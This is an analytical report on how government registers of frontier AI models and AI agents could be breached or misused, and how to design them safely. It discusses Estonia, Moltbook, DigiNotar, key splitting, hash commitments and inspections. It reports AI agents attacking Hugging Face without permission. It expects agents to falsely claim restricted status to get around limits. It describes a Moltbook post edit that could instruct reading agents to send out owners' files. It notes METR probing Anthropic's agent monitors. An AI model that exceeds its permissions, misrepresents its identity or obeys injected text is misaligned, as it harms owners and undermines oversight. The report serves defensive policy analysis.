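| Register | What governments cut | What it cost | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU company owners | Readers | Journalists and campaigners face delays and refusals | New access rules, late in most of the 18 countries |
| US company owners | Companies covered | Most of the register's purpose | Foreign companies only |
| Consolidated Audit Trail | Fields and old records | Slower identification of customers | Kept; the SEC proposes to run it |
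| Chemical accident scenarios | Online access and bulk copies | Neighbours must travel to read them | Reading rooms remain |
| REACH | Nothing comparable; some fields were restricted from the start | The public cannot see exact amounts or customers | In force |

The government's deletions from the audit trail did the least harm because someone else still held the data. Restricting who could read the registers in Europe did more harm because journalists had no other official source for many of the names. Exempting domestic companies from FinCEN's register did the most harm, even though the register still exists.

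These five cases show that officials can reduce a register's risk considerably and still use it, which was hardly apparent from the debates over ContactPoint and the identity card register. But five cases are too few to show that narrowing a register usually works better than abolishing it, and the American cuts happened partly because the government wanted less regulation in general.

### Where AI developers differ

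Replacing names with codes works in the audit trail because each code could belong to any of millions of investors. It would hardly work for twenty AI developers, because a thief who found an entry for an unnamed model with 3 trillion parameters, on sale since 3 March, would know it was Heron 2.

Limits on copying would also be weaker. A visitor allowed ten entries a month, as in the chemical reading rooms, could read the whole AI register in two months. A foreign intelligence service could easily send such a visitor, or set up a company that claims to want Northfield as a supplier, which is close to one of the EU's accepted reasons for looking up an owner. Eligibility checks keep out curious strangers and casual criminals much better than they keep out a patient state.

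Entries in an AI register also go out of date faster than entries about a chemical plant, so officials could publish or delete many of them much sooner. But slow access is less useful, because a researcher who waits three months for permission may read about a model that nobody sells any more.

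## What changes when AI agents must be registered?

A register of frontier models might hold entries from twenty developers, and officials would consult each entry a few times a year. A register of AI agents could hold millions of entries, most linked to a private person. Banks, shops and government offices might consult it every time an agent tried to do something. The register might also issue or store credentials, the secrets or certificates that prove an agent's identity and let it act.

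Suppose Liis, a freelance designer in Tallinn, uses an agent built on Heron 2 to file her tax return, pay her bills and look for a cheaper phone contract. Heron 2 needs only one entry in a model register, however many customers it has. An agent register would need a separate entry for each customer's agent, including Liis's. If each of Estonia's roughly 1.3 million residents had one agent, and each agent dealt with twenty services a day, those services would consult the register about 26 million times a day, or 300 times a second.

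| | Model register | Agent register |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | Tens now, perhaps a few hundred by 2030 | Possibly millions |
| People it identifies | Owners and contacts at each company | The user behind each agent |
| How often others consult it | Occasionally | Possibly at every transaction |
| What a thief gains from a copy | Trade secrets and help with later attacks | A list of users, and the power to act for them if the copy includes credentials |
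| Effect of an hour offline | Officials wait | Agents may be unable to act |

The risk calculation for a model register covered only information theft. An agent register could also let criminals act in other people's names, give officials a record of what people's agents do, and stop a country's agents all at once if it failed.

### Estonia's agent code

Estonia has gone further than any other country towards a public register of agents. Its residents already use a state digital identity to sign documents and even to marry, but the system is designed only for human users. An agent can therefore use a government service only by logging in with its owner's credentials (Stan, 2026, *Estonia to give AI agents their own ID numbers*). Once logged in, it can do everything its owner can.

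ERR News' *Experts consider Estonia's plan to register AI agents dangerous* describes a foreign entrepreneur with an Estonian digital identity who already uses Anthropic's Claude to deal with the tax office and manage bank accounts. He only occasionally types in a security code himself.

In June 2026 Prime Minister Kristen Michal announced that Estonia would give agents their own digital identities, with limited powers. According to the Government of Estonia's *Prime Minister Michal*, an owner should be able to specify whether an agent may only view data, prepare a document, draw up a payment or spend up to a certain amount. Liis could let her agent fill in her tax return but keep the final submission for herself. This would be better than giving it her full identity.

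Registration would do less about agents that break rules. An ID code helps a service recognise an agent that identifies itself honestly, but an agent that is breaking in has no reason to present one. ERR News' *AI agents will not get Estonian ID codes and responsibility will stay* reports that in July OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, without permission. According to the evaluation group METR, about 1,200 agents worked together and 700 of them joined the attack.

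By September the government had dropped personal identification codes for agents and stressed that the owner would stay responsible for whatever an agent did. The October bill would instead let a person register an extra "agent code" to separate what they do themselves from what a machine does for them. The codes would go into a central database, where a service could check which agent was acting for whom.

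The first plan also let companies register agents and let one person register several. The government narrowed this to one agent per private individual, at least to begin with. The limit keeps the database smaller, but it fits badly with the aim of restricting each agent's powers. If Liis wants one agent for taxes and another for shopping, she would have to give a single agent both jobs or let the second, unregistered agent log in as her, a practice the government wanted to end.

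#### Cybernetica's criticism

Cybernetica, a company that helped build Estonia's online government, sent the ministry 11 pages of comments on the bill. It called the text deficient and contradictory, and considered it dangerous to adopt in that form.

Cybernetica's development manager, Arne Ansper, explained the main problem in ERR's interview *Cybernetica arendusjuht*. If Liis and her agent have separate accounts at the tax office but both log in with her ID card, the tax office cannot tell which of them is using it. It has to rely on the agent to declare that it is the agent and has fewer rights. Ansper expects an agent to abuse this sooner or later, because agents look for ways around obstacles. American and Chinese companies also control most of the models that agents run on.

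Ansper thinks the only remedy is to give each agent account its own login credentials, as secure as an ID card. Someone who runs a hundred agents with different tasks would need the equivalent of a hundred cards. If the credentials were weaker than the cards and people still gave their agents full powers, the whole system would become less secure. The bill provides for the register but not for these credentials, and he thinks registration without them achieves nothing.

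He also doubts that Estonia needs a central register of agents at all. He thinks it could keep agents traceable in a much less centralised way by using methods that engineers are developing for the EU's digital identity wallet, an app for proving facts about oneself. Each organisation could also solve the problem for itself. Liis's bank, for example, could offer her an extra login that can only pay bills of up to €200, and no state agency would have to record that she uses an agent.

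Only the Government Office approved the bill by the deadline; no ministry did. The Competition Authority and the Data Protection Inspectorate criticised it. The Estonian Association of Information Technology and Telecommunications supported the bill's general direction, but its president, Ats Albre, thought the text left it unclear who was responsible when, for example, an agent sends a company's data to the statistics office. He wanted certainty that it would be the person behind the agent.

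#### The minister's reply

Liina Vahtras, the minister of economic affairs and industry, answered that lawyers and engineers were working in parallel. In her experience, slow legislation often holds up major innovations, so she wanted the law ready before the technology. She also pointed out that registration would be voluntary and services could refuse agents. If the engineers found the plan too complicated or expensive, the state could drop it and lose little.

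A law passed now would commit Estonia to a central database before its engineers know whether they need one, though Vahtras is right that an unused legal power exposes nobody's data. A voluntary code can also become compulsory in practice, for example if most banks turn away agents without one. Ansper has the better argument on the central point, because giving an agent a number in a database does not restrain it if it can still use its owner's ID card.

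The cabinet approved the bill on 12 November, according to *Estonia’s Code for AI* (Teige, 2026). The Estonian business newspaper Delovye Vedomosti reported that supporters called it a bold step and critics called it a publicity stunt. Ministers had hoped to have the bill in parliament by early November, but the cabinet's approval is the last reported step.

Vahtras wanted the law changed by the end of the year, which now looks unlikely. ERR News' *Opposition stalls 2027 budget and climate law debates* reports that parliament had only two sitting weeks left in 2026 after a recess, and that opposition parties were blocking the agendas of two committees. Those disputes concern other bills, but they leave less time for this one.

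### How Moltbook exposed 1.5 million agents

Hardly any government registers of AI agents exist, so nobody has broken into one yet. The nearest case is Moltbook, a privately run social network where AI agents post messages and vote on them. Its founder said AI had written all of its code. In January 2026, Moltbook claimed to have 1.5 million registered agents.

*Hacking Moltbook*, by the security company Wiz, describes how the company's researchers opened Moltbook in an ordinary browser and read the program code that the site sends to every visitor. Within minutes they found the address of its database and a key for connecting to it. Visitors can safely see such a key if the owner has set rules about which records each visitor may read, but Moltbook had not set them.

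The researchers next queried the database for a few agents' names and secret tokens. It should have rejected the query, but it returned the data as though they were administrators. The researchers then mapped about 4.75 million records by guessing the names of other tables and reading the error messages. These records included 1.5 million tokens, about 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents.

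Each token worked like a password, so anyone who had copied the table could have posted and sent messages as any agent on the site, including the most popular ones. Some of the private conversations contained keys to OpenAI accounts, so Moltbook's mistake exposed accounts at an unrelated company.

Wiz contacted Moltbook at 21:48 UTC on 31 January. By 23:29 Moltbook had closed the tables of agents and owners. An hour later, Wiz's researchers found that strangers could still change posts, which they confirmed by editing one. Moltbook blocked this at 00:44 and closed the last exposed tables at 01:00, a little over three hours after the first message.

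The ability to change posts was probably more dangerous than the leak of email addresses. Thousands of agents read Moltbook, and agents sometimes obey instructions in text they read. An attacker could have edited a popular post to instruct every agent reading it to send over its owner's files.

The tables also showed that the registration numbers meant little, because only 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each. Anyone could register millions of agents with a simple program, and a human could post while pretending to be an agent. An official register that didn't check its applicants would also fill up with mass registrations and humans posing as agents.

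Moltbook was a new website that its founder had built in a hurry, so we can't infer from it how often a government agency would make such a mistake, though California's Department of Justice did make a similar one with its gun-permit data. The same risk would apply to any register that keeps working credentials in one table, because anyone who read the table could immediately act as every agent in it. By contrast, a thief who stole twenty entries like Heron 2's would still have to attack each developer separately.

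Estonia has not settled the technical design of its database, so it is unclear whether it would hold credentials. If it held only codes and names, a thief would learn who uses an agent but could not log in as that agent. That protection would last only as long as services did not accept the code as proof of identity. Stolen social security numbers are valuable in large part because many American companies have accepted them as such proof.

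### When the issuer of credentials fails

A criminal who controls the body that issues credentials can create new ones instead of stealing them. This happened in 2011 to DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued the certificates browsers use to check that a website is genuine. Browsers accepted a DigiNotar certificate for any website, even if the site's owner wasn't a DigiNotar customer.

An intruder entered DigiNotar's network in June 2011 and began issuing false certificates in July. The security company Fox-IT (2012), which investigated for the Dutch government, counted at least 531 in *Black Tulip*. DigiNotar noticed the intrusion in July and cancelled the false certificates it could find, but it missed one for Google's websites and did not warn the public.

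Someone used the missing certificate to impersonate Google to people in Iran and could have read their email. Fox-IT found traces of about 300,000 IP addresses that had received the false certificate, nearly all of them Iranian. The fraud came to light in late August, when an Iranian Gmail user reported a warning from Google's Chrome browser, which made an extra check on certificates for Google's sites.

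Browser makers then stopped accepting all of DigiNotar's certificates, including the genuine ones. This also caused a problem for the Dutch government, which used the certificates for its websites and for connections between official computers. The government took over running the company and asked Microsoft to delay its update in the Netherlands to give public bodies time to replace their certificates. DigiNotar was bankrupt before the end of September.

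Neither the Iranian victims nor Google had ever dealt with DigiNotar. An agency that issued agent credentials could expose bystanders in the same way. If services accepted any credential the agency issued, an intruder could create an agent in the name of Liis's neighbour, who has never used one and has no reason to look for it. Vahtras's assurance that nobody has to register would not protect the neighbour.

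Like the Dutch government, officials would then have to choose between cancelling every credential at once, which would stop honest people's agents, and leaving false agents at work while they sorted through the entries. If the register covered twenty developers, officials could telephone each one and issue new credentials in a day, but with a million private users it might take weeks.

### What a register's log would reveal

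When a service checks an agent in a central register, the register's operator learns that the agent is using that service. If the operator logs the checks, and Liis's agent is checked twenty times a day, the log will gain 7,300 entries about her a year. Even without a record of what her agent did, checks by a pharmacy, a debt adviser and a divorce lawyer in the same week would reveal plenty about her life. Britain's abolished identity register could have held a similar log, but with fewer entries, because people do not show an identity card twenty times a day.

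Businesses could also track people without seeing the log. If Liis's agent gives the same code to a bookshop and an insurer, the two companies can compare records and learn that they have the same customer. Estonia's limit of one code per person would make this easier, because her agent would use the same code for everything it did.

Estonia's data tracker shows residents which public bodies have looked at their records, an unusual protection against snooping by officials. In ERR's *Valitsus liigub andmejälgija kohustuslikuks muutmisega edasi*, the justice and digital minister, Liisa Pakosta, says the tool has exposed several cases of misuse. Public bodies have so far joined voluntarily, connecting 22 databases, and a separate bill would extend the tracker to about 300 more.

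If the extension covered the agent database, Liis could see that a tax inspector had opened her log. She would learn of a police search only after the investigation had ended. The tracker would not help much against a thief who copied the whole log. It also works best when people check it regularly, which most people probably don't do.

### What happens when the register is offline

A central register that works 99.9% of the time is offline for nearly nine hours a year. At 300 checks a second, one hour offline would affect about 1.1 million actions. Many could wait, but Liis might miss a tax deadline or a payment due that day.

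If services let agents act unchecked whenever the register was down, criminals would have a reason to flood it with requests and send in false agents during the outage. If services instead refused all agents until the register recovered, the same attack could stop a large part of a country's online business.

The register could reduce this dependence by issuing each agent a signed credential that services can check without contacting the register. Liis's agent could keep working through a short outage, and the register would receive far fewer requests to log. However, cancellations would take effect more slowly. If a credential is valid for 24 hours and a thief steals it in the morning, services that do not consult the register may accept it until the next day.

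### Plans in other countries

Singapore is trying a more distributed method. Biometric Update's *Singapore explores internet domain system to identify and track AI agents* reports that the country's media and technology regulator is working with GoDaddy, Infoblox, Cloudflare and Google on using the domain name system to identify agents. Computers use this system to turn a website's name into a numerical address, and thousands of organisations each run their own part of it. In October the four companies showed a working demonstration that checked agents' identities during transactions between independent platforms.

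In such a scheme, Northfield could publish details of its agents under its own web address, where a shop could look them up. No single file would list every agent. The entry would prove that the agent belongs to whoever controls the address, but not that the owner is honest, since a fraudster can also buy an address. Outages could still happen. In October 2016 an attack on Dyn, a company that ran part of the address system, made Twitter, Netflix and other large sites hard to reach for hours.

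Tin Pei Ling, a member of Singapore's parliament, wants a national register of AI agents modelled on Singpass, the state's digital identity system. The register would link each agent to an accountable organisation and list what the agent may do. The government is considering the idea. Jasmin Lau, a senior minister of state, prefers to build on existing infrastructure and step in where industry leaves gaps. This approach avoids Estonia's problem of writing the law before anyone has tested the technology.

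In June 2026, US Senator Mark Warner published a draft AI AGENT Act. According to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*, the draft would create a federal register of trusted agents and require agents to behave like fiduciaries, such as trustees, who must put their clients' interests first. It is meant to give consumers a choice of agents as well as protection from them.

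A list of *trusted* agents goes beyond registration, because someone has to decide which agents deserve trust. If shops and banks admitted only agents on the list, being listed would work much like having a licence. A small developer could lose its business while it waited for approval, and a criminal who got one agent onto the list would benefit from the trust people place in the others.

The United Arab Emirates has focused on the state's own agents, with a central "control tower" that logs what agents in the federal government do. Singapore's public service is building GovHarness, a shared platform that also lets developers monitor their agents. A government has a strong case for recording its own agents' actions, since a citizen who loses a benefit needs to know what the software did. But the log could contain a lot of information about the citizens whose cases the agents handle.

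Kommersant reports that Russia's economy ministry has proposed rules for identifying an AI agent, its operator and the person it acts for when the agent makes a purchase. The government would test the rules in an experimental legal regime before writing permanent law. The proposal deals with contracts and liability for damage, and does not include a register.

### Identifiers without a list of people

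Researchers proposed identifiers for agents before governments did. In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Chan, Ezell, Kaufmann and colleagues considered identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs, and warned that all three could harm privacy and concentrate power in the hands of whoever collects the information.

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt, Wills and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving identifiers to particular instances of AI systems, such as a single chat session. Someone dealing with an agent could use its identifier to find out which system it runs on, what safety certificates it has and who to contact if it malfunctions. The paper argues that identifiers are most justified where an agent could have a large effect, for example when it handles money or contacts real people.

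If Liis's agent used a new session identifier for each task, instead of a lasting code like Estonia's, the bookshop and the insurer could not match their records by comparing numbers. The company that issued the identifiers could still connect them to her, so the risk of tracking would move from the state to that company.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro, Hardjono and colleagues, 2025) adapts the technology that lets people log in to one website with an account from another. The user issues a signed statement that names the agent and states what it may do. A service checks the signature and the limits before it lets the agent act. These statements are close to the separate, restricted credentials that Ansper asks for, and they do not require a national register of agents.

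It does need somebody to confirm that Liis is the person who signed. In Estonia that could be the existing identity system, which already holds her details, so a new database would add little. In a country without a national digital identity, a few large technology companies that already handle people's logins would probably do it. An intruder at one of those companies could do much the same damage as an intruder in a state register.

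## Can a register be designed so that a breach does little harm?

For most purposes, a register can be designed so that a breach does little harm, but each protection makes the register slower or less informative. The authority can collect fewer facts, store secret facts separately from public ones, and divide the key to the secret file among several people. It can also leave the most dangerous material with the developer and send inspectors to read it there. This last measure would remove the most risk, but inspectors cannot yet reliably tell whether the records of a training run as large as Heron 2's are true.

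### Collect less and delete it sooner

A breach cannot expose data the authority never collected, so lawmakers can ask which decision an official will make with each field. Nobody's duties depend on whether Heron 2 has 96 layers or 110, so the register can omit the number of layers. It has to include computation because that determines whether the law applies, but officials only need to know that the model passed 10^26 operations.

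The individual test results that McKernon and colleagues want to collect would help researchers, but few official decisions need them. The drawback of a short form is that officials can't answer questions nobody foresaw. To find out next year how many developers use a certain training method, for example, they would have to write to all twenty and wait for replies.

Deletion dates limit how much a single breach exposes. If twenty developers each file a new entry twice a year, a register that deletes nothing holds 400 entries after ten years, while one that deletes entries after two years holds 80. Deletion would reduce the harm by a smaller proportion than it reduces the number of entries, because most old entries are worth little to a thief, except those that describe methods for misusing models with public weights.

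Officials lose some history when they delete entries. A court might need to know in 2035 who was responsible for a model sold in 2027, so officials should keep names and dates longer than technical details. When they delete an entry, they also have to delete any backup copies of it.

The law should also specify what happens if the register's legal authority ends, because officials kept the American chemical-site files after that programme lapsed. It could require officials to lock the secret file at once and delete it after 90 days unless legislators renew the register. Without the waiting period, an ordinary legislative delay could destroy a working register.

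### Keep the public list on a separate computer

McKernon and colleagues would split a register into a public search page and a closed file. This split protects the secret fields best if the search page runs on a computer that does not hold them and cannot connect to the computer that does. Officials would copy approved fields to the public computer, and no data would travel the other way. A misconfigured web page, like the one that exposed California's gun-permit records, could then reveal only what was already public.

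McKernon and colleagues also argue that a mostly closed register would be quicker to set up, partly because it would face less public scrutiny. That is a weak argument for secrecy, because scrutiny is one way to discover poor security. The authority could publish how many entries the register holds, how often officials open them and how many requests other agencies make, without revealing anything about a model.

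McKernon and colleagues suggest that governments draw on ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security, to protect the closed file. An organisation that meets the standard has an orderly process for finding and reducing its risks, but a capable intelligence service could still breach its systems.

### Divide the key

The authority can encrypt the closed file and divide the key among five holders, so that any three can open it together. The holders might be the regulator, a court, an auditor, a data protection office and a university. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method for this in 1979. It uses the fact that three points determine a parabola, while infinitely many parabolas pass through any two points. A computer draws a random parabola that crosses the vertical axis at the secret key and gives each holder one point on it. Any three holders can combine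 their points to redraw the curve and find the key. The method uses special arithmetic to ensure that two holders learn nothing about the key from their points.

Suppose each holder has an independent 5% chance each year of losing a share to thieves, the same figure as in the earlier breach example. The chance that exactly three lose theirs is 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95², or 0.113%. Adding the chances that four or five do gives about 0.12%, compared with 5% if one office held the whole key.

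However, a thief could collect shares over several years. After ten years, each holder has a 40% chance of having lost a share, and there is a 32% chance that at least three have lost one. If the authority replaces all the shares every year, so that old shares don't work with new ones, the ten-year risk falls to about 1.2%.

The calculation also fails if the holders use the same software. Suppose all five store their shares in one program, and there is a 2% chance each year that attackers find a flaw in it and take every share. The yearly risk is then at least 2%, however careful each holder is. To get most of the benefit, the holders need different software, suppliers and staff.

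Requiring all five holders would make theft harder, but it would also make the file harder to open in an emergency. If each holder has a 10% chance of being unreachable on a given night, officials could open the file on 99% of nights if any three holders were enough, but on only 59% if all five were needed. Divided keys also don't protect a file while someone is reading it, because the reader's computer then holds an unencrypted copy. They suit material that officials open a few times a year, but would be of little use for a file that is open all day.

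### Leave the records with the developer

Officials could collect much less if they could be sure that a developer would not change its records before an inspection. A hash commitment gives them that assurance. With Northfield's training log, which records the settings, data and progress of the run, it would work like this:

1. Northfield adds a long random number to the end of the log.
2. It runs the result through a hash function, a public formula that turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, typically 64 letters and digits.
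3. It files the fingerprint with the authority and keeps the log and the random number.
4. Months later, an inspector visits Northfield, runs the same formula on the log and the number, and compares the result with the filed fingerprint.

If the fingerprints match, the log is the one Northfield had on the filing date. If somebody had changed one comma, the fingerprint would be completely different. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second log with the same fingerprint, or to work backwards from a fingerprint to a log.

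The random number matters most for short facts. Without it, a thief who stole a fingerprint of Heron 2's computation figure could run the formula on every likely value, from 1.0 to 10.0 × 10^26, and find the match within 91 attempts. Northfield should also file a separate fingerprint for each part of its records, so that it can show an inspector the computation figure without revealing the test results.

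*AIBoMGen* (2026) suggests what such a filing might look like. The system produces a signed list of a model's components, with hashes that an outsider can check against the model and data. So far it handles only simple prediction tasks on tables and images.

A hash commitment cannot show that the log was accurate when Northfield wrote it. If an engineer left out half the computation before filing, the false log would still pass the check. The commitment also cannot reveal a second training run that has no log.

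The developer also has to keep the records. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, points out that state laws make developers report incidents without specifying what evidence they must keep. A register that relied on fingerprints would need developers to have a duty to keep records, because a fingerprint is useless once the log it was made from is deleted. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that training data or customers' prompts kept for later checks could leak from the company, though each leak would expose only one developer.

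### Can an inspector tell whether the log is true?

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that developers file hashes of their training logs and let officials check the originals later. To catch false logs, software built into each chip would save a hash of the part of the model in the chip's memory. It would do this at random moments, so the developer could not know when to substitute something harmless.

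Inspectors would later examine a random sample of chips and require the developer to produce a log that accounts for the hashes on them. The developer would load the log into a computer cluster that both sides trusted and that had no outside connection. The cluster would check the log against its filed fingerprint, then rerun a few short stretches of the training to see whether each saved version led to the next. Inspectors would see the results of these checks but not the data or the weights.

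The sampling is fairly efficient for very large runs. Shavit calculated that a developer with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips would need about 60 chip inspections a year for a 90% chance of catching a forbidden run of 1.27 × 10^26 operations within 30 days of its end. The same developer would need about 24,000 inspections a year for a run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. The method therefore suits a register with a high threshold much better than one with a low threshold for specialised models.

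It also has large gaps. Shavit left open how to detect a skilfully forged log, which is easier for a developer to produce because it knows the true one. Committing to the training data before the run begins would make forgery harder, but that is difficult in reinforcement learning, where the model produces much of its own training data during the run. Inspectors could also miss a run on chips they did not know about. To address this, Shavit proposes a directory of who owns every advanced chip. That would be another central register, and it would be useful to a saboteur if it also recorded where the chips were.

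#### Newer methods

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, describe a way to produce a trustworthy log with less overhead. After every training step, their system adds a signed record to a chain, with a compact fingerprint of the model before and after the step. It then repeats a random 1% of the steps to check that the results match the record. At that rate, it would have only a 1% chance of catching a developer who falsified one step, but about a 95% chance of catching one who falsified 300 (1 − 0.99^300). In tests, training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory.

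The largest model in those tests had 2 billion parameters, while Heron 2 has 3 trillion. The practical version also depends on a scrambled program that runs on the developer's own machines, and Liu and Sharma assume that the developer cannot forge the program's behaviour. That assumption is reasonable for a university group competing on a leaderboard, but a company hiding a $140 million training run would have much more reason to attempt the forgery.

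*OVIG* (2026) has a committee check random parts of a run instead. This relies on most committee members being honest and does not keep data private if it is opened in a dispute, so it is poorly suited to protecting trade secrets.

Zero-knowledge proofs would avoid most of this reliance on trust, because they let a company prove that a statement about its data is true without revealing the data. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, report that anyone can check such a proof in seconds or less, but that producing one is slow. Proving one step of light retraining for a model of 3 to 13 billion parameters takes two to four minutes, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. If the same ratio applied to Heron 2's whole run, the proof would cost about $140 billion. Special chips that certify which program they are running are much faster, as Xia and colleagues note,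 but inspectors then have to trust the manufacturer.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation needed by proving only how the finished model performs, not how the developer trained it. The developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test questions, so the developer cannot tune the model to them. For a text of 512 tokens, the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds to prove for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one of 13 billion.

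An official could use this to confirm that Heron 2 scores well on a safety test without seeing its weights. But the auditor has to know the model's architecture, which Northfield wants to protect. The proof also covers only the weights that Northfield committed to, so officials would need to check separately that customers get the same model.

Some facts are hard to prove in this way, however much a developer spends. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız show in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) that no general zero-knowledge method can cover every computation that depends on an outside source, such as a person's judgement. Such a method becomes possible if the source signs its answers. If biologists judged whether Heron 2's replies about viruses were dangerous, each would have to sign their verdicts before Northfield could build a private proof on them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees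 for AI Compute* (2025) adds that checking which goals a developer trained a model to follow, without exposing private information, is still an open problem.

For now, officials can use hash commitments to stop developers from rewriting their records, but they will need people on site to judge whether developers wrote those records honestly in the first place.

### Inspectors on site

Nuclear inspectors have dealt with this problem for half a century. The International Atomic Energy Agency's standard agreement lets a country ask inspectors to examine particularly sensitive design information on its own premises instead of sending them a copy, provided that they can come back and look again. Shavit adds that the agency keeps some of its detection methods secret, so a cheat does not know which tests to prepare for. An AI authority could do the same.

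The Chemical Weapons Convention has more detailed rules, because its inspectors enter ordinary chemical factories full of trade secrets. During a challenge inspection, which one country can demand of another, the host may cover sensitive equipment and log off its computers. It may also limit the analysis of samples to whether listed chemicals are present, so that inspectors can detect a banned substance without learning the recipes for the factory's products. Inspectors sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave.

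Inspectors have made thousands of routine visits under the convention, but in its first 25 years no country demanded a challenge inspection. The rules for the most hostile cases are therefore largely untested.

#### Evaluators inside AI companies

AI companies have begun to give outside evaluators access by agreement. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early model versions since GPT-4. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a month-long pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR worked with each company's most capable internal models and could read their unedited reasoning.

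This kind of access reveals things that a form would not. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring and securing its internal AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. For a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR also read five passages missing from the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

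The arrangements became closer in autumn 2026. Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's (*An update on independent evaluators*, October 2026). It cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions, and its other evaluators get less access and narrower rights to publish. OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, November 2026). Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

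Redactions can still remove a lot. When METR assessed in November how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, the company withheld most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it might help competitors. Readers had to take METR's conclusion on trust. The pilot report includes a statement of whether the redactions removed anything important to the conclusions, and a law could copy this partial remedy.

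These evaluators are there by contract and do not work for the state, so they are not a substitute for a public authority. A law could give official inspectors a right of entry, or require companies to hire approved auditors. StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes a proposed second New York law that would require independent audits licensed by the state.

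Inspection also shifts some of the concentrated risk to the inspectors. Staff at METR have seen non-public information from four of the leading developers, so a spy might learn more from METR's laptops than from any one company's. If inspectors read documents on site and take away only their conclusions, there is much less to steal, although they will still remember some of what they read.

### Sharing reports between authorities

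In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposes that states share developers' confidential reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. New York's AI office sits inside its Department of Financial Services, so the state would not have to build a system from scratch. If twenty developers now send quarterly risk summaries to both New York and California, sharing could cut filings from 160 a year to 80.

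The platform's effect on security depends on whether the states keep their own copies of the reports. Suppose three states hold the reports and each has a 5% yearly risk of a breach. The chance that at least one of them loses the reports in a given year is 14%. If they all read the reports on the platform and kept no copies, and the platform also had a 5% risk, the chance would fall to 5%. If each state downloaded a copy from the platform, there would be four places to attack and the chance would rise to 19%.

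A shared platform also concentrates risk. It would hold AI reports beside financial records, which gives thieves two reasons to break in, and a password stolen from the least careful state might expose every state's reports. The proposal is attractive for short incident reports that several states need quickly. States that share detailed risk summaries should at least block downloads and limit each official to the reports they need.

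### Records requests and leaks by officials

A journalist or competitor can sometimes obtain a file just by asking for it. The US Freedom of Information Act exempts confidential business information, and the Supreme Court read that exemption broadly in a 2019 case about a newspaper's request for individual shops' sales under the food stamp programme. The court ruled that such figures are confidential at least when a business normally keeps them private and the government has assured it of privacy.

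That protects trade secrets fairly well. It protects hazardous findings less well, especially those that government testers make themselves, because the exemption covers only information from outside the government. An AI law can avoid the uncertainty by naming the protected fields. It should not exempt the whole register, since the public could not then find out whether officials had opened entries improperly or ignored late filings.

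Criminal penalties apply to officials who leak on purpose. A federal employee who reveals a company's trade secrets without authority can be imprisoned for up to a year and must be fired, but that law does not cover state employees. The threat of up to five years in prison for leaking tax returns did not stop Charles Littlejohn, a contractor, from giving news organisations the tax records of Donald Trump and thousands of other wealthy Americans. A judge gave him the full five years in January 2024, when the records had already been public for years.

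Penalties probably deter most staff, but they don't deter foreign hackers or prevent honest mistakes. They can also stop an employee from reporting a colleague who misuses the register. The law therefore needs to protect anyone who reports such misuse to an independent inspector or a legislative committee.

### The Heron 2 entry, redesigned

The table applies these choices to the fields in the original entry. Three of the five key holders must act together to open items marked "divided key".

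| Field | Public list | Closed file | Left at Northfield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation and model | Northfield Models Ltd; address for legal papers; Heron 2, on sale since 3 March | Duty telephone line | Nothing more |
| Openness | Closed | Nothing | Nothing |
| Size | Nothing | Fingerprint | Total and active parameters |
| Computation | 10^26 to 10^27 operations | Fingerprint of the training log | Exact figure and full log |
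| Training data | Text, images and audio | Fingerprint | Amount and sources |
| Architecture | Nothing | Nothing | Layers and the new method for long documents |
| Hardware | Nothing | Nothing | Cluster capacity and cloud provider |
| Security | Nothing | Date and result of the last outside audit | The two-person rule and other controls |
| Evaluations | Nothing | Divided key: virus safeguard can fail; serious; repair due in June | Scores and the method of attack |
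| Uses | Office work and programming | Divided key: finds flaws in other firms' software | Examples |
| Monitoring after release | Nothing | Auditor's confirmation that it works | Alarm levels and responses |

A thief who copied the closed file without the divided key would get a telephone number, some meaningless fingerprints and a few audit results. With the key, the thief would also learn where each developer's safeguards were weak, but not how to get past them. The entry no longer lists a cloud provider together with a cluster's capacity, so it would not help anyone work out which building to attack.

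Officials could no longer check from their desks whether a model's size, data and computation are consistent; an inspector would have to do that at Northfield. Officials could follow trends only in tenfold ranges, and they would see a pattern across several developers only when the key-holders met to open the weakness summaries, perhaps every quarter. If Northfield went bankrupt or refused to admit inspectors, the authority would have fingerprints but nothing to compare them with. The law would need to bind whoever took over the company's records and make refusal a serious offence.

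The design also costs money, because it replaces stored data with skilled people. Sending two inspectors to each of twenty developers for two weeks, twice a year, would take 160 working weeks a year, or about four full-time staff. New York's reported budget could probably cover their salaries, but the state would be competing for these staff with the companies they inspect.
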